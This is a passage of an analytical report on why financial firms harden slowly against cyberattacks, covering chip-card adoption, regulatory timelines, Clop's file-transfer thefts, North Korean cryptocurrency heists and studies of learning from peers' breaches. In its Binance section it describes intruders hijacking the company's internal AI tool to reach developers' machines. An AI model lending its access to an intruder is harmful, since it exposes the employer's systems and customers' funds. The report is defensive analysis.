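Chips only help if both the card and the shop's terminal use them, and for years US shops had little reason to pay for new terminals. When a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss. No law required shops to buy chip terminals, but in October 2015 the card networks made shops without them liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). The bank could then reclaim the loss from the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal, the loss stayed with the bank.

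The US move to chip cards began before the Target breach. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) traces it to 2011, and Visa announced the liability shift in August of that year, more than two years before the breach. The breach may have sped up the move. Target brought forward its own chip programme, and in October 2014 President Obama ordered chips for government payment cards. But in September 2015, 21 months after the breach became public, fewer than one in ten US storefronts accepted chip cards. The share was 44% in March 2017, more than three years after the breach and 17 months after the liability shift took effect (Visa, 2017), and 63% a year later (Visa, 2018). Meanwhile, in 2014, thieves used malware similar to that in the Target breach to steal the details of 56 million cards from Home Depot.

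Visa (2019) reports that counterfeit fraud in March 2019 was 87% lower than in September 2015 at shops that had installed chip terminals, and 62% lower at all US shops. The 62% figure is the better measure of hardening, because criminals could take counterfeit cards to shops without chip terminals, which would reduce fraud at the protected shops without reducing the total.

Some of the fraud moved online. Between 2015 and 2016, fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 of in-person card payments but rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents per $100 of remote payments (Federal Reserve, 2018). Remote payments' share of fraud by value rose from less than half to 58.5%, according to regreport.info's *Credit card use rising, study finds* (2017). Observers had expected this shift. Britain had adopted chips about a decade earlier, and by 2015 remote payments made up 70% of its card fraud, as Digital Transactions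 noted. Chips can't explain all of the rise, however. On US debit cards, the remote fraud rate rose only slightly between 2015 and 2017 and then fell until 2019.

The success of chip cards against fraud in shops is also less clear for debit cards. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the counterfeit fraud rate for debit payments on networks such as Visa and Mastercard had not declined after the move to chips. Banks' losses from in-person fraud fell, but those of merchants and cardholders rose. Visa's figures compare single months and are not limited to debit cards, so both findings could be right if most of the improvement was on credit cards. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) found that the in-person fraud rate on these debit networks fell between 2021 and 2023, but rose on the networks that normally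 require a PIN.

### How quickly authorities can impose rules

Chip cards spread under the card networks' private rules. Public authorities can impose binding rules too, but financial supervisors have usually taken years to do so.

| Rule | Proposed | First duties applied | Last main duties applied | Proposal to last duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | September 2016 | August 2017 | March 2019 | About 30 months |
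| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | September 2020 | January 2025 | January 2025 | About 52 months |

The regulation from New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers in the state, took effect in March 2017, less than six months after the proposal. Firms got extra time for each group of duties, with the longest period for supplier security. DORA applies to most kinds of financial firm in the EU and sets rules for managing technology risk, reporting incidents, testing systems and overseeing critical suppliers. EU lawmakers took more than two years to agree on it, then gave firms two years to prepare. SWIFT, which has weaker powers, took 35 months from the Bangladesh theft.

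US pipeline operators faced a much faster process. On 7 May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, can issue urgent directives without first consulting the public. Within three weeks it issued one requiring operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and review their defences. A further directive in July required specific protections against ransomware and other attacks. Operators complained that these requirements were too rigid for industrial equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote them to let operators choose how to meet a set of security goals. The speed probably made the original rules worse. The directives show that an authority can impose requirements within weeks of an attack, but not how soon the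 pipelines became harder to break into.

### Conditions for fast hardening

No central body compelled the banks to act in 2012. The OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks) advised them in December to share information and check their suppliers' defences, but the largest had already begun. Compulsion matters more for institutions that have no urgent reason to act, such as the thousands that never joined Sheltered Harbor, though even then it doesn't guarantee results. In August 2026 the same New York regulator acknowledged that an IT software flaw it had warned banks about had affected some of the firms it oversees (Pape, 2026, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*). By then, its rules on suppliers had applied for more than seven years.

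The type of remedy seems to matter more than how well people know it. Defenders in the fast cases knew what to do, but US shops were slow to adopt chip cards even though they had known about them for years and had seen them work abroad. *Payment Card Fraud Rates in the United States Relative to Other Countries* (Hayashi, 2019) found that the US still had a much higher in-person fraud rate than other countries after it converted. A bank facing a flood of traffic could buy bandwidth and filtering from a supplier without touching the systems that hold its accounts. Most SWIFT users, however, had to rebuild part of their own network, and shops had to replace their terminals and get the new ones approved.

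The spread of chip terminals is the best evidence that people move faster when delay costs them money. The card networks gave petrol stations until October 2017 to convert their pumps, then postponed the deadline twice, to April 2021. Many stations put off the work, and criminals kept copying cards' magnetic stripes at their pumps. A large possible loss isn't enough to make firms hurry, though, if they doubt it will happen to them. Any bank on the SWIFT network could have lost tens of millions of dollars, but each could reasonably think that thieves would choose another. Large US banks in the autumn of 2012, by contrast, had good reason to expect an attack within weeks, in some cases because the attackers had published their names.

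A continuing attack sustains this expectation, but only among those it harms. The number of fraudulent credit card payments in the US rose from 14.0 million in 2012 to 30.4 million in 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018). Few shops installed chip terminals in those years, because the banks were paying for most of the counterfeit fraud. The banks flooded with traffic, by contrast, suffered the outages themselves and could buy the remedy.

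## Why have the same kinds of attack kept succeeding?

Between December 2020 and late 2025, criminals using the name Clop stole data in bulk through five business programs, one after another. Over much of the same period, North Korean hackers robbed a string of cryptocurrency firms, and in October 2026 they took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. In both series, each major attack was publicly known before the next one happened. Firms mostly repaired the flaw or step that had just failed, and the attackers came back through a different one. By contrast, the US banks flooded with traffic in 2012 could buy a defense that also worked against the next flood.

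### Data theft through business software

Firms use file-transfer software to exchange large or sensitive files, such as payroll records, with outsiders. The server usually has to be reachable from the internet, and it often holds files from many clients. An attacker with a zero-day in such a product can copy data from hundreds of firms within days without exploring their internal networks. Clop did this, then threatened to publish the files on its website unless the victims paid. It generally didn't lock their machines.

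| Product | Attacks began | Organisations affected | Some financial victims | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion FTA | December 2020 | Fewer than 100 | Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Flagstar Bank | December 2020, with more in January |
| GoAnywhere | January 2023 | About 130 | Hatch Bank | February 2023 |
| MOVEit | May 2023 | More than 2,700 | Flagstar Bank, Deutsche Bank, Genworth (all through suppliers) | Four days after the attacks began |
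| Cleo | October–December 2024 | Several hundred | Western Alliance Bank | October 2024 (incomplete), then December |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | August 2025 or earlier | About 100 | Allianz UK | October 2025 |

The MOVEit count comes from the security company Emsisoft, which also estimated that the thieves took data on about 95 million people. Accellion supplied its own figure. The other three figures rely largely on claims by Clop, which had reason to exaggerate. Unlike the other products, Oracle E-Business Suite is used to run firms' accounts and personnel records, but like them it holds a lot of data and is often open to the internet.

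Each product had its own flaw, which was of little use to Clop once customers had installed a working patch. But Clop reused the same broad method at intervals of about 25, 4, 17 and 10 months. Each time, it found an unknown flaw in a program that stores other people's files, copied everything and demanded money. Prompt patching could not have saved the first victims of each campaign, because no working patch existed yet. The WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, by contrast, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

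A firm could still have prepared for the next unknown flaw by keeping less on the server. If it deletes each file once the recipient has collected it, a thief gets a few days' files instead of several years'. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand learned this when its Accellion system was breached. A KPMG review found that staff had come to use the system for storing files as well as sending them. Deleting files would have helped GoAnywhere and MOVEit customers equally, while Accellion's patch did nothing for them.

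Flagstar Bank, a US lender, lost customer data in the first campaign and again in the third. In the third, the thieves took the data from Fiserv, which processes payments and accounts for many banks and was using MOVEit. Flagstar could therefore have fixed everything on its own servers after 2021 and still lost data in 2023.

### Cryptocurrency thefts before Binance

Whoever can use a secret number called a private key controls the cryptocurrency, because the network carries out any valid transaction signed with that key. No intermediary bank can query a misspelled name, as one did during the Bangladesh theft. Large holders therefore often require several people or computers to approve a payment, and attackers have concentrated on those approvals.

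| Victim | Date | Approximate loss | Who was deceived | How the attackers got approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | March 2022 | $620 million | An engineer at the company that built it | Took over five of nine approving computers |
| DMM Bitcoin | May 2024 | $308 million | An employee of its wallet supplier | Altered a genuine payment request |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.4 billion | Probably a developer at its wallet supplier | Altered the page on which staff approved payments |
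| Binance | October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Two of its engineers | Submitted withdrawals through an internal service |

At Ronin, a network built for an online game, the engineer had reportedly opened a fake job offer. The company controlled four of the nine approving computers and could still use a fifth because nobody had cancelled a temporary permission from the previous year. The company noticed the theft six days later. In April 2022, within weeks of the theft, US authorities publicly warned that North Korean hackers were sending fake job offers to engineers at cryptocurrency firms, in a campaign they called TraderTraitor. In June, thieves took about $100 million from another cryptocurrency network, Harmony, and the FBI later tied that theft to the same campaign. The reuse time was about three months, even though an official warning had described the method.

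The theft from Bybit also had a precedent. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million after its staff approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. Seven months later, attackers altered a web page, belonging to the supplier Safe, that Bybit's managers used to approve transfers. The managers saw a routine payment, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

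After the Bybit attack, Safe rebuilt the affected systems and gave signers ways to check a transaction independently. Makers of signing devices pushed for screens that show in plain language what the user is about to approve. These are real changes, but nobody has published a count of the exchanges that adopted them, so the share that hardened is unknown. The changes are also narrow, because a clearer screen helps a person who is deciding whether to sign, and the attackers at Binance got withdrawals through without deceiving the signers.

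### The Binance theft

The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports Binance's first findings. In June, an employee who worked on the company's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the intruders had already been able to learn who else was on the wallet team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

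Nine days later, they took about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes from five "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance's staff suspended withdrawals after an alert about large transfers, but this didn't stop every transfer. Binance had no procedure for cancelling the permissions that the attackers had given themselves and had to create one during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance got about $2.85 billion frozen, or 45% of the total, and promised to repay its customers.

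Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that private keys had leaked. It said the attackers had reached an internal service and submitted withdrawals there. If that is right, Binance lost the money even though its keys stayed secret, because a system trusted to use them accepted an intruder's withdrawal requests. Bangladesh Bank lost its money in much the same way ten years earlier.

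The fake job interview deceived a Binance engineer more than four years after the US government described that approach. Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation. The bureau had already blamed the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, for the Bybit theft and for the theft of nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Earlier in October, another exchange, Bitget, had blamed North Korean hackers for a loss of more than $387 million.

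So far Binance has promised to spend more on AI-enabled detection, set up a fund for security research and work with AI companies. It is too early to say whether other exchanges have restricted what their developers' computers can do.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the Binance hack was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad, and "none of it required a model". Segal says security specialists have spent years asking what hackers can do with their own AI, and much less time on the AI tools that companies install for their staff. Such a tool may have access to many internal systems, and an intruder who takes over an employee's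 computer may be able to use that access.

Segal is right that earlier thieves managed similar steps without AI, but the Binance attackers may still have used it to write code or prepare the interview. It is also unclear how much of the work Binance's tool did on 20 October, so whether this was an AI-enabled attack depends on whether that step was a material part of it. The laundering afterwards looked automated, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but Tom Robinson of the tracing company Elliptic thought ordinary automation under human oversight was more likely than an AI agent. Whether AI was involved matters less for hardening than it seems, because running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal recommends, would have blocked the September intrusion either way.

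### What testers find at supervised firms

Cryptocurrency exchanges have faced lighter supervision than banks, so their failures may be weak evidence about the rest of finance. Better evidence on large British firms comes from CBEST, a programme that the Bank of England and the other UK financial regulators have run since 2014. Testers imitate real attacks on the live systems of banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures, and the regulators publish the common findings without naming the firms.

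CBEST findings change little from year to year. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* again stresses basic cyber hygiene, the simple practices that prevent many common incidents. In the *2024 CBEST thematic*, testers found weak passwords, passwords stored in readable text, accounts with too many permissions and unpatched systems. Some firms had not separated the network where developers write software from the one that serves customers. Monitoring tools failed to detect stolen data leaving the firm, and staff fell for phishing. The *2025 CBEST thematic*, which draws on 13 assessments, reports all of these weaknesses again. The 2025 testers also got in through help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling.

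The same weaknesses could keep appearing in the reports even if British finance was improving in those years, because each report covers only the firms tested in that cycle. Suppose that 39 firms all store passwords in readable text, testers visit 13 different firms each year, and every firm fixes the problem after its test. The testers will find the weakness at all 13 firms in each of the three years, even though all 39 firms will have fixed it by the end. The reports also list common weaknesses without giving the share of firms that had each one, so readers could miss a fall from twelve firms to five. And testers need only one way in, so they will usually find something even at a firm with good security.

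The same caution applies to apparent progress. In 2024 the firms scored lowest on planning their threat intelligence and on gathering and using it day to day. By 2025 most rated that day-to-day work their strongest area. The firms may have improved within a year, or a more confident group may have filled in the questionnaire.

But the 39 firms also reveal a weakness in the sector, because the firms tested in the third year could have read two reports about readable passwords before the testers arrived, and none of them acted. If something similar happened in Britain, each firm hardened only after its own test. To find out, the regulators could retest the same firms and publish the share with each weakness, alongside the share among firms tested for the first time.

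### Why the weaknesses last

Some of the systems are old. Accellion's file-transfer product was about 20 years old when Clop attacked it, a few months before the company withdrew support in April 2021. Accellion had been urging customers to move to its successor. Organisations also can't patch systems they have forgotten about. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority for cyber security, explains in the 2024 CBEST report that as organisations grow, they accumulate equipment and software and lose track of some of it.

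Suppliers spread a weakness to firms that may not know they have it. Many pension funds and insurers lost data in the MOVEit campaign because they used PBI Research Services, which checks records to find customers who have died. Thieves robbed Bybit and DMM Bitcoin through the suppliers of their wallet software. The Bank of England lists attacks through suppliers among the scenarios that its testers met most often in 2025, and notes that firms find them hard to deal with. A bank can inspect its own servers at any time, but it usually needs a contractual right to inspect a supplier's, and it may have no contract with the supplier's suppliers.

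The party that could prevent an attack often bears only part of the harm. The 95 million people whose data was exposed in the MOVEit attack did not choose the software and could not have patched it, yet they have to watch for fraud in their names. Its maker, Progress Software, faced many lawsuits, but the US securities regulator closed its investigation in 2024 without recommending action. This explanation works less well for cryptocurrency exchanges. Bybit and Binance both promised to cover their customers' losses, which gave them a strong financial reason to prevent them. Even so, some of the harm falls on others. Bybit covered a loss that began at Safe, and Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, points out that North Korea spends stolen money on its weapons programme.

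Repairs often fix only part of the problem. Cleo, which makes file-transfer software, released a patch in October 2024, but the security company Huntress found in December that attackers could still break into patched servers. Binance's response in June, a new computer and new passwords, removed the intruders from that machine. But the wallet developers still had access that could lead to a theft, and the attackers now had a better idea of whom to target. The Bank of England noted in its 2025 findings that quick fixes generally deal with the immediate flaw but leave causes such as poor records of equipment or weak control of suppliers, which lead to new flaws.

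Warnings also fail to reach the people who need them. Accellion released its first patch in December 2020, but according to KPMG, a fault in Accellion's email system kept the notice from reaching the Reserve Bank of New Zealand until January, after the theft. Fortra, which makes GoAnywhere, put its first warning on a page that only customers could open, and many people learned of it from a journalist. At Binance, the fake job interview used as bait may have discouraged reporting, though Segal has no evidence that it did. To report a suspected fake interviewer, an employee has to admit to having looked for another job on a company laptop. Segal suggests that firms promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

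Regulators have also been cautious about sharing information. They sent the CBEST findings for 2021 and 2022 as letters to the executives responsible for cyber security. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority first published the findings in full with a later report, as it announced in *Cyber resilience good practice for firms*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of a bank's weaknesses would help attackers. But the findings name no firms, and smaller institutions outside the programme could have used them earlier.

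Meanwhile, attackers prepare their next campaign. Investigators at Kroll found signs that Clop was experimenting with the MOVEit flaw as early as July 2021, nearly two years before the mass theft and only months after the Accellion campaign. Clop was probably already working on MOVEit while Accellion's customers were replacing their product. The potential earnings make such preparation worthwhile. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, estimated that Clop would earn $75 million to $100 million from MOVEit even though very few victims paid. Because Clop needed only one new flaw every year or two, defenders would have had to secure every product of this kind to end the series.

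### The case that defence is improving

A list of successful attacks can make defenses look weaker than they are, because it leaves out the attacks that failed. Binance detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, besides the one that succeeded. If each counts as one attempt, Binance stopped 98% of them and still suffered what may be the largest theft in history.

Healey and Jain's 2025 paper found that software was becoming more secure while most measures of damage stayed high or rose, and it offers a way to reconcile the two. The number of successful attacks is *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of attempts and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and 2% succeed, there are 20 victims. If defenders then halve the success rate to 1% but attackers make 4,000 attempts, there are 40 victims, twice as many as before. Healey and Jain's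 indicators of vulnerability mostly bear on *p*, which can't be calculated from the number of victims without the number of attempts, and hardly anyone has that.

Faster detection is among the clearest signs of progress. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time intruders spent in a network before someone noticed fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024. Part of that fall comes from ransomware gangs announcing themselves, but defenders have also improved. Faster detection helps most against intruders who need weeks to explore, as SWIFT found when banks began catching thieves before they reached the payment system. It helps less when attackers need only minutes, and Mandiant found that some MOVEit victims lost data within minutes of the break-in. Binance had nine days to find the attackers on its wallet developers' computers, but then only four minutes to save the XRP.

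Clop's dependence on zero-days may be a sign that defenders have closed off easier routes. Unknown flaws are hard to find, and a group that could get the same data with a stolen password or an old flaw would have less reason to look for them. But the CBEST findings are evidence against this for at least some large firms, where testers still got through using weak passwords and missing patches.

Even the figures on losses are ambiguous. According to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, the average reported loss per attack attributed to North Korea rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, Greig reports. But Binance lost as much as 34 attacks of that average size. If the average includes Binance, that one theft could account for the whole increase, and the typical attack may have become no more damaging. Healey and Jain's measures can show that the typical firm has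 become harder to rob, but they are much less informative about the risk of another theft as large as Binance's, because an attacker who can try many rich firms needs to succeed against only one.

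## Do institutions learn from attacks on their peers?

Clop's campaigns and the cryptocurrency thefts are cases in which defences failed, so they can't show how firms usually respond to an attack. Studies that compare hundreds or thousands of firms, mostly across many industries, find that victims tend to add defences, at least after serious attacks. The evidence on peers is thinner and mixed. Some studies find better internal controls at firms whose peers suffered a breach, but in one careful comparison, firms that were similar to the victims but escaped attack seem to have added nothing to their core defences in four years.

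### Ransomware victims and similar firms

A firm that buys a firewall after an attack might have bought one anyway, because firms in general have been buying more security products. Researchers try to separate the effect of the attack from this trend with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much a group of attacked firms changed, then subtract the change over the same period in a group of similar firms that were not attacked. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a fall in prices. The result is the effect of the attack, provided that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

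Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, applied this method to 102 US organisations that publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. They paired each victim with an organisation of similar size, in the same narrowly defined industry, that had no known attack. They looked up both groups' security products for 2018 and 2022 in a commercial database.

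The researchers counted how many types of protection each organisation had, because a second firewall adds less than a first defence of another kind. They singled out four core categories: firewalls, software that controls who can log in to what, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect records from across a network to reveal intruders. They also counted how many of the database's twelve security categories each organisation had, and how many of the five functions it covered that a US government framework recommends for every organisation, from identifying risks to recovering from an attack.

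| Average number covered | Victims, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All categories (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Framework functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |

The two groups were nearly equal in 2018. For the core categories, the estimated effect of an attack is

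(1.91 − 1.31) − (1.37 − 1.41) = 0.60 − (−0.04) = 0.64.

This is equivalent to 64 of every 100 victims each adding one core category that they would otherwise have lacked. The standard error is 0.185, so the true effect is probably between about 0.3 and 1.0 categories per victim. The researchers had no data from before 2018, so they couldn't check whether the groups had been changing at the same rate before the attacks.

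The other group matters more for judging whether attacks on some organisations prompt others to improve their defences. These organisations shared the victims' industries and had two years of ransomware attacks to learn from, yet their average core coverage fell from 1.41 to 1.37. This does not necessarily mean that they learned nothing.

The study can't show whether firms learn from attacks on their peers, because its comparison firms are themselves peers of the victims. Let *g* be the change that would have happened in both groups anyway, *v* the effect of suffering an attack, and *s* the effect of seeing others suffer one. The victims' change is *g* + *v* = 0.60, and the peers' change is *g* + *s* = −0.04. Subtracting the second from the first gives *v* − *s* = 0.64, so the method shows how much more the victims responded than their peers, but not how much the peers responded.

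The peers' own figures also don't establish whether they responded to the attacks, because the database classified products differently in 2022. This barely affects the comparison between victims and peers, since the new system applied to both, but it makes each group's change over time unreliable. Suppose the new system lowered everyone's count of core categories by 0.34 and peers responded to the attacks by adding 0.30. Their average would still have fallen by 0.04, and the effect on victims would have been 0.94. Changes in the database could also make peers appear to have added more than they did. Their total number of security products rose from 2.46 to 5.11, but part of that rise may come from the database's wider coverage in 2022.

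A firm can also own security products and still be insecure. It may have nobody to read its monitoring system's alerts, or it may protect every computer except the one the intruder finds. The purchases probably help, since a study by Gandal and others (2023), cited by Hajizada and colleagues, found that firms with security products in place were less likely to suffer a data breach. But even the victims had products in fewer than two of the four core categories on average in 2022. Hajizada and colleagues acknowledge that the database may be missing some products. It lists firewall software at only 27% of firms, which seems too low.

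Victims also moved towards the largest security vendors and those that sell several kinds of product. This may be sensible for each firm, but it increases the danger from shared software. Hajizada and colleagues are somewhat reassured by their finding that no vendor was among the five largest in more than one core category, but IBM appears in two categories on their own list.

### What victims pay for

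Few firms spend more on security after an ordinary breach. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used a British government survey that asked 722 firms between 2018 and 2020 what they had done since their most disruptive breach of the past year to prevent another. Only 30 of them, about 4%, said they had increased spending on cybersecurity. Others may have made changes that cost little, such as new passwords or stricter access rules. Most of the breaches were also minor, typically costing in the low thousands of pounds or less, whereas ransomware attacks that become public are usually serious.

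Firms with costlier breaches were more likely to report extra spending. The survey recorded costs on a twelve-step scale, from under £100 to £5 million or more, and the odds of extra spending rose by about 27% with each step. The link seemed stronger when an outsider, such as a customer or the police, had discovered the breach, but so few firms reported extra spending that this difference is uncertain. Shaikh and Siponen suggest that firms take discovery by an outsider as a sign that their own monitoring failed.

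Larger companies show a clearer response in their accounts. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, matched US listed companies hit in 338 incidents with similar companies that had no incident, and followed both for a year before and a year after. On average, the victims' operating costs and capital spending rose and stayed higher, they took on more liabilities to pay for this, and their earnings fell. After data breaches, companies borrowed and invested in repairs and better systems, whereas ransomware mostly disrupted their business and reduced their earnings, without a comparable increase in investment.

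This does not necessarily contradict the finding that ransomware victims bought more kinds of protection. Half of the victims in the accounting study had assets of more than $5.7 billion, so a new monitoring system would hardly show on their balance sheets. The studies also cover different periods after the attack, and some victims may have bought the products after the first year.

Some of what firms spend after a breach goes towards repairing their reputation. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared the job advertisements of breached firms with those of other firms. After a breach, firms sought more cybersecurity staff, but also more public relations and legal staff, and they often recruited the public relations staff first. Spending after a breach can therefore include a good deal that does nothing to prevent another.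 Firms may also become more cautious in general. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others (2025), in which breached firms spent more on information technology but started fewer new projects. This caution could leave a firm more exposed if it puts off replacing an old, insecure system.

It is hard to tell whether all this makes victims safer. *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks* (Wu, 2025), a dissertation on US listed companies, found that the odds of a later breach were about 36 times higher for firms that had just had one. This seems to contradict the IMF's finding that recently attacked firms were slightly less likely to suffer another attack. But Wu's calculation does not adjust for a firm's size or the value of its data, and criminals keep returning to large firms with valuable data even if those firms improve. The figure therefore mostly reflects which firms attract attacks,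 and is weak evidence about whether they learned.

The timing of the investment also matters. Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared proactive security investments in healthcare, made before a breach, with reactive ones, made afterwards. According to Hajizada and colleagues' summary, the proactive investments were more cost-effective and led to fewer later breaches. Organisations that invest early may be better run, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the result makes one bank's loss more useful as a warning to others, because a bank that improves its defences in response is investing before any breach of its own.

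### What peers change

*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches* (Ashraf, 2022) gives the most encouraging evidence that companies learn from attacks on their peers. US listed companies must disclose any "material weakness" in their internal controls, meaning a fault serious enough that a major error in their accounts could go unnoticed. After breaches at their peers, companies that had not been breached themselves reported fewer such weaknesses overall and fewer in information technology, such as poor control over who can change financial records. They were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

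This is close to the third stage of a sector's response, the installation of controls, and it concerns the right firms. But these controls exist to keep the accounts accurate, and a company could pass every test of its accounting systems and still leave a file-transfer server open to Clop. Reported weaknesses can also fall because nobody looks for them, though that seems unlikely here. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) found that auditors charged companies more in a year when an industry peer disclosed a breach. The higher fees may partly pay for the auditors' own risk, but they probably also reflect more checking. Auditors see many companies' systems, so they can pass on lessons from a breached client to others that never heard the details.

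Changes in what companies write are easier to measure. Wu counted cybersecurity terms in the risk sections of about 70,000 annual reports from 2005 to 2022. The average report contained 480. After its own breach, a company used about 23 more than would otherwise be expected, or roughly 5%. After a competitor's breach, it used seven or eight more, or less than 2%.

Even this small response from peers may not be real. Companies in some industries, such as retail, may suffer more breaches and also write more about cybersecurity every year. When Wu allowed for such lasting differences between industries, the effect of a company's own breach hardly changed, but the effect of a competitor's breach disappeared. Wu suggests that peers' responses may be concentrated in particular industries. Another possibility is that there was no general response.

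Writing more about cybersecurity would be weak evidence of hardening in any case. In Wu's data, the companies that wrote most about it were more likely to suffer a breach later, presumably because they knew they were exposed. Breaches at competitors did not predict a company's own. Wu suggests this may be because companies heed the warning, but the result would be the same if a competitor's breach neither raised the danger nor changed anyone's behaviour.

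Banks have learned from each other outside cybersecurity. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after others had failed or nearly failed. Local failures and near-failures helped a bank more than distant ones, whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift, a lender specialising in savings and home loans. Other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures, possibly because banks can learn what worked from a recovery but mainly what to avoid from a failure.

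Learning may not explain all of this, because when a local bank closes, the survivors can take over its customers. But a bank that nearly fails remains a competitor, so the finding on near-failures is better evidence of learning.

It is less clear that banks would learn from cyberattacks in the same way. Local bankers know each other's markets, and a bad property loan across town is an obvious warning to a bank with similar loans. Attackers can reach any bank through the internet, and the most relevant peer may be a bank on another continent that runs the same software. Banks often don't know which other banks run the same software as they do. The victim may also keep the attack method secret, as Banco del Austro did. Ashraf argues that regulators can reduce exposure across the market by making it easier to disclose incidents, which would help most with secrecy.

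Firms also copy each other without waiting for an attack. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of Finnish security managers who followed other firms when choosing security products. Copying can spread a good defence quickly once a few respected firms have adopted it, but it can also delay everyone if each firm waits for the others to move first. Interviews with security decision-makers by Weishäupl and others (2018), which Shaikh and Siponen discuss, suggest that waiting is common, since firms preferred to leave things as they were without an incident.

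### Why peers' share prices are a poor guide

Several studies use share prices to measure how one firm's breach affects its peers. Haislip and colleagues examined 353 breaches from 2010 to early 2018 and found that shares in the victim's industry peers fell by an average of 0.13% more than expected over the three days around the announcement. The combined loss was roughly $148 million per breach, across about 33 peers. The average peer, with a market value of $3.35 billion, lost about $4.5 million, which is much smaller than an ordinary daily move in a share price.

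Researchers disagree about whether an incident helps or hurts the victim's peers. Wu found that peers' shares often rose after a malicious breach, perhaps because investors expected customers to leave the victim for its competitors. *Understanding the Economic Consequences of Information Security Incidents* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 177 incidents in China and found losses among peers. These losses were smaller when the cause was a management failure than when it was a technical flaw, perhaps because investors thought other firms were more likely to share the technical flaw.

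Share prices reflect what investors expect, so none of these movements is evidence of hardening. If other banks' shares fall after a theft, investors may think those banks have the same weakness and have not yet fixed it. A large fall could push managers to act, but a 0.13% fall is unlikely to.

### Why a near miss can reassure

Peers may also fail to act because they draw the wrong conclusion from having escaped. If two banks have the same weakness and thieves happen to pick one, the other has had a near miss, meaning that it escaped disaster only by chance. Its managers could recognise that they were lucky, or they could conclude that their defences are good.

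Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested how people judge near misses. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but ratings after a failure differed significantly. Managers judged this way have little reason to investigate a near miss.

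In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone received the same data about failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. This counts against a rational explanation they considered, that a system that has survived several close calls may be sturdier than it looked.

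How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people about hurricanes, cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Another bank could interpret the Bangladesh theft either way, because most of the $951 million never left the New York Fed, but a street name in Manila was all that saved most of it. The bank is more likely to check its own payment machines if it focuses on how close the thieves came.

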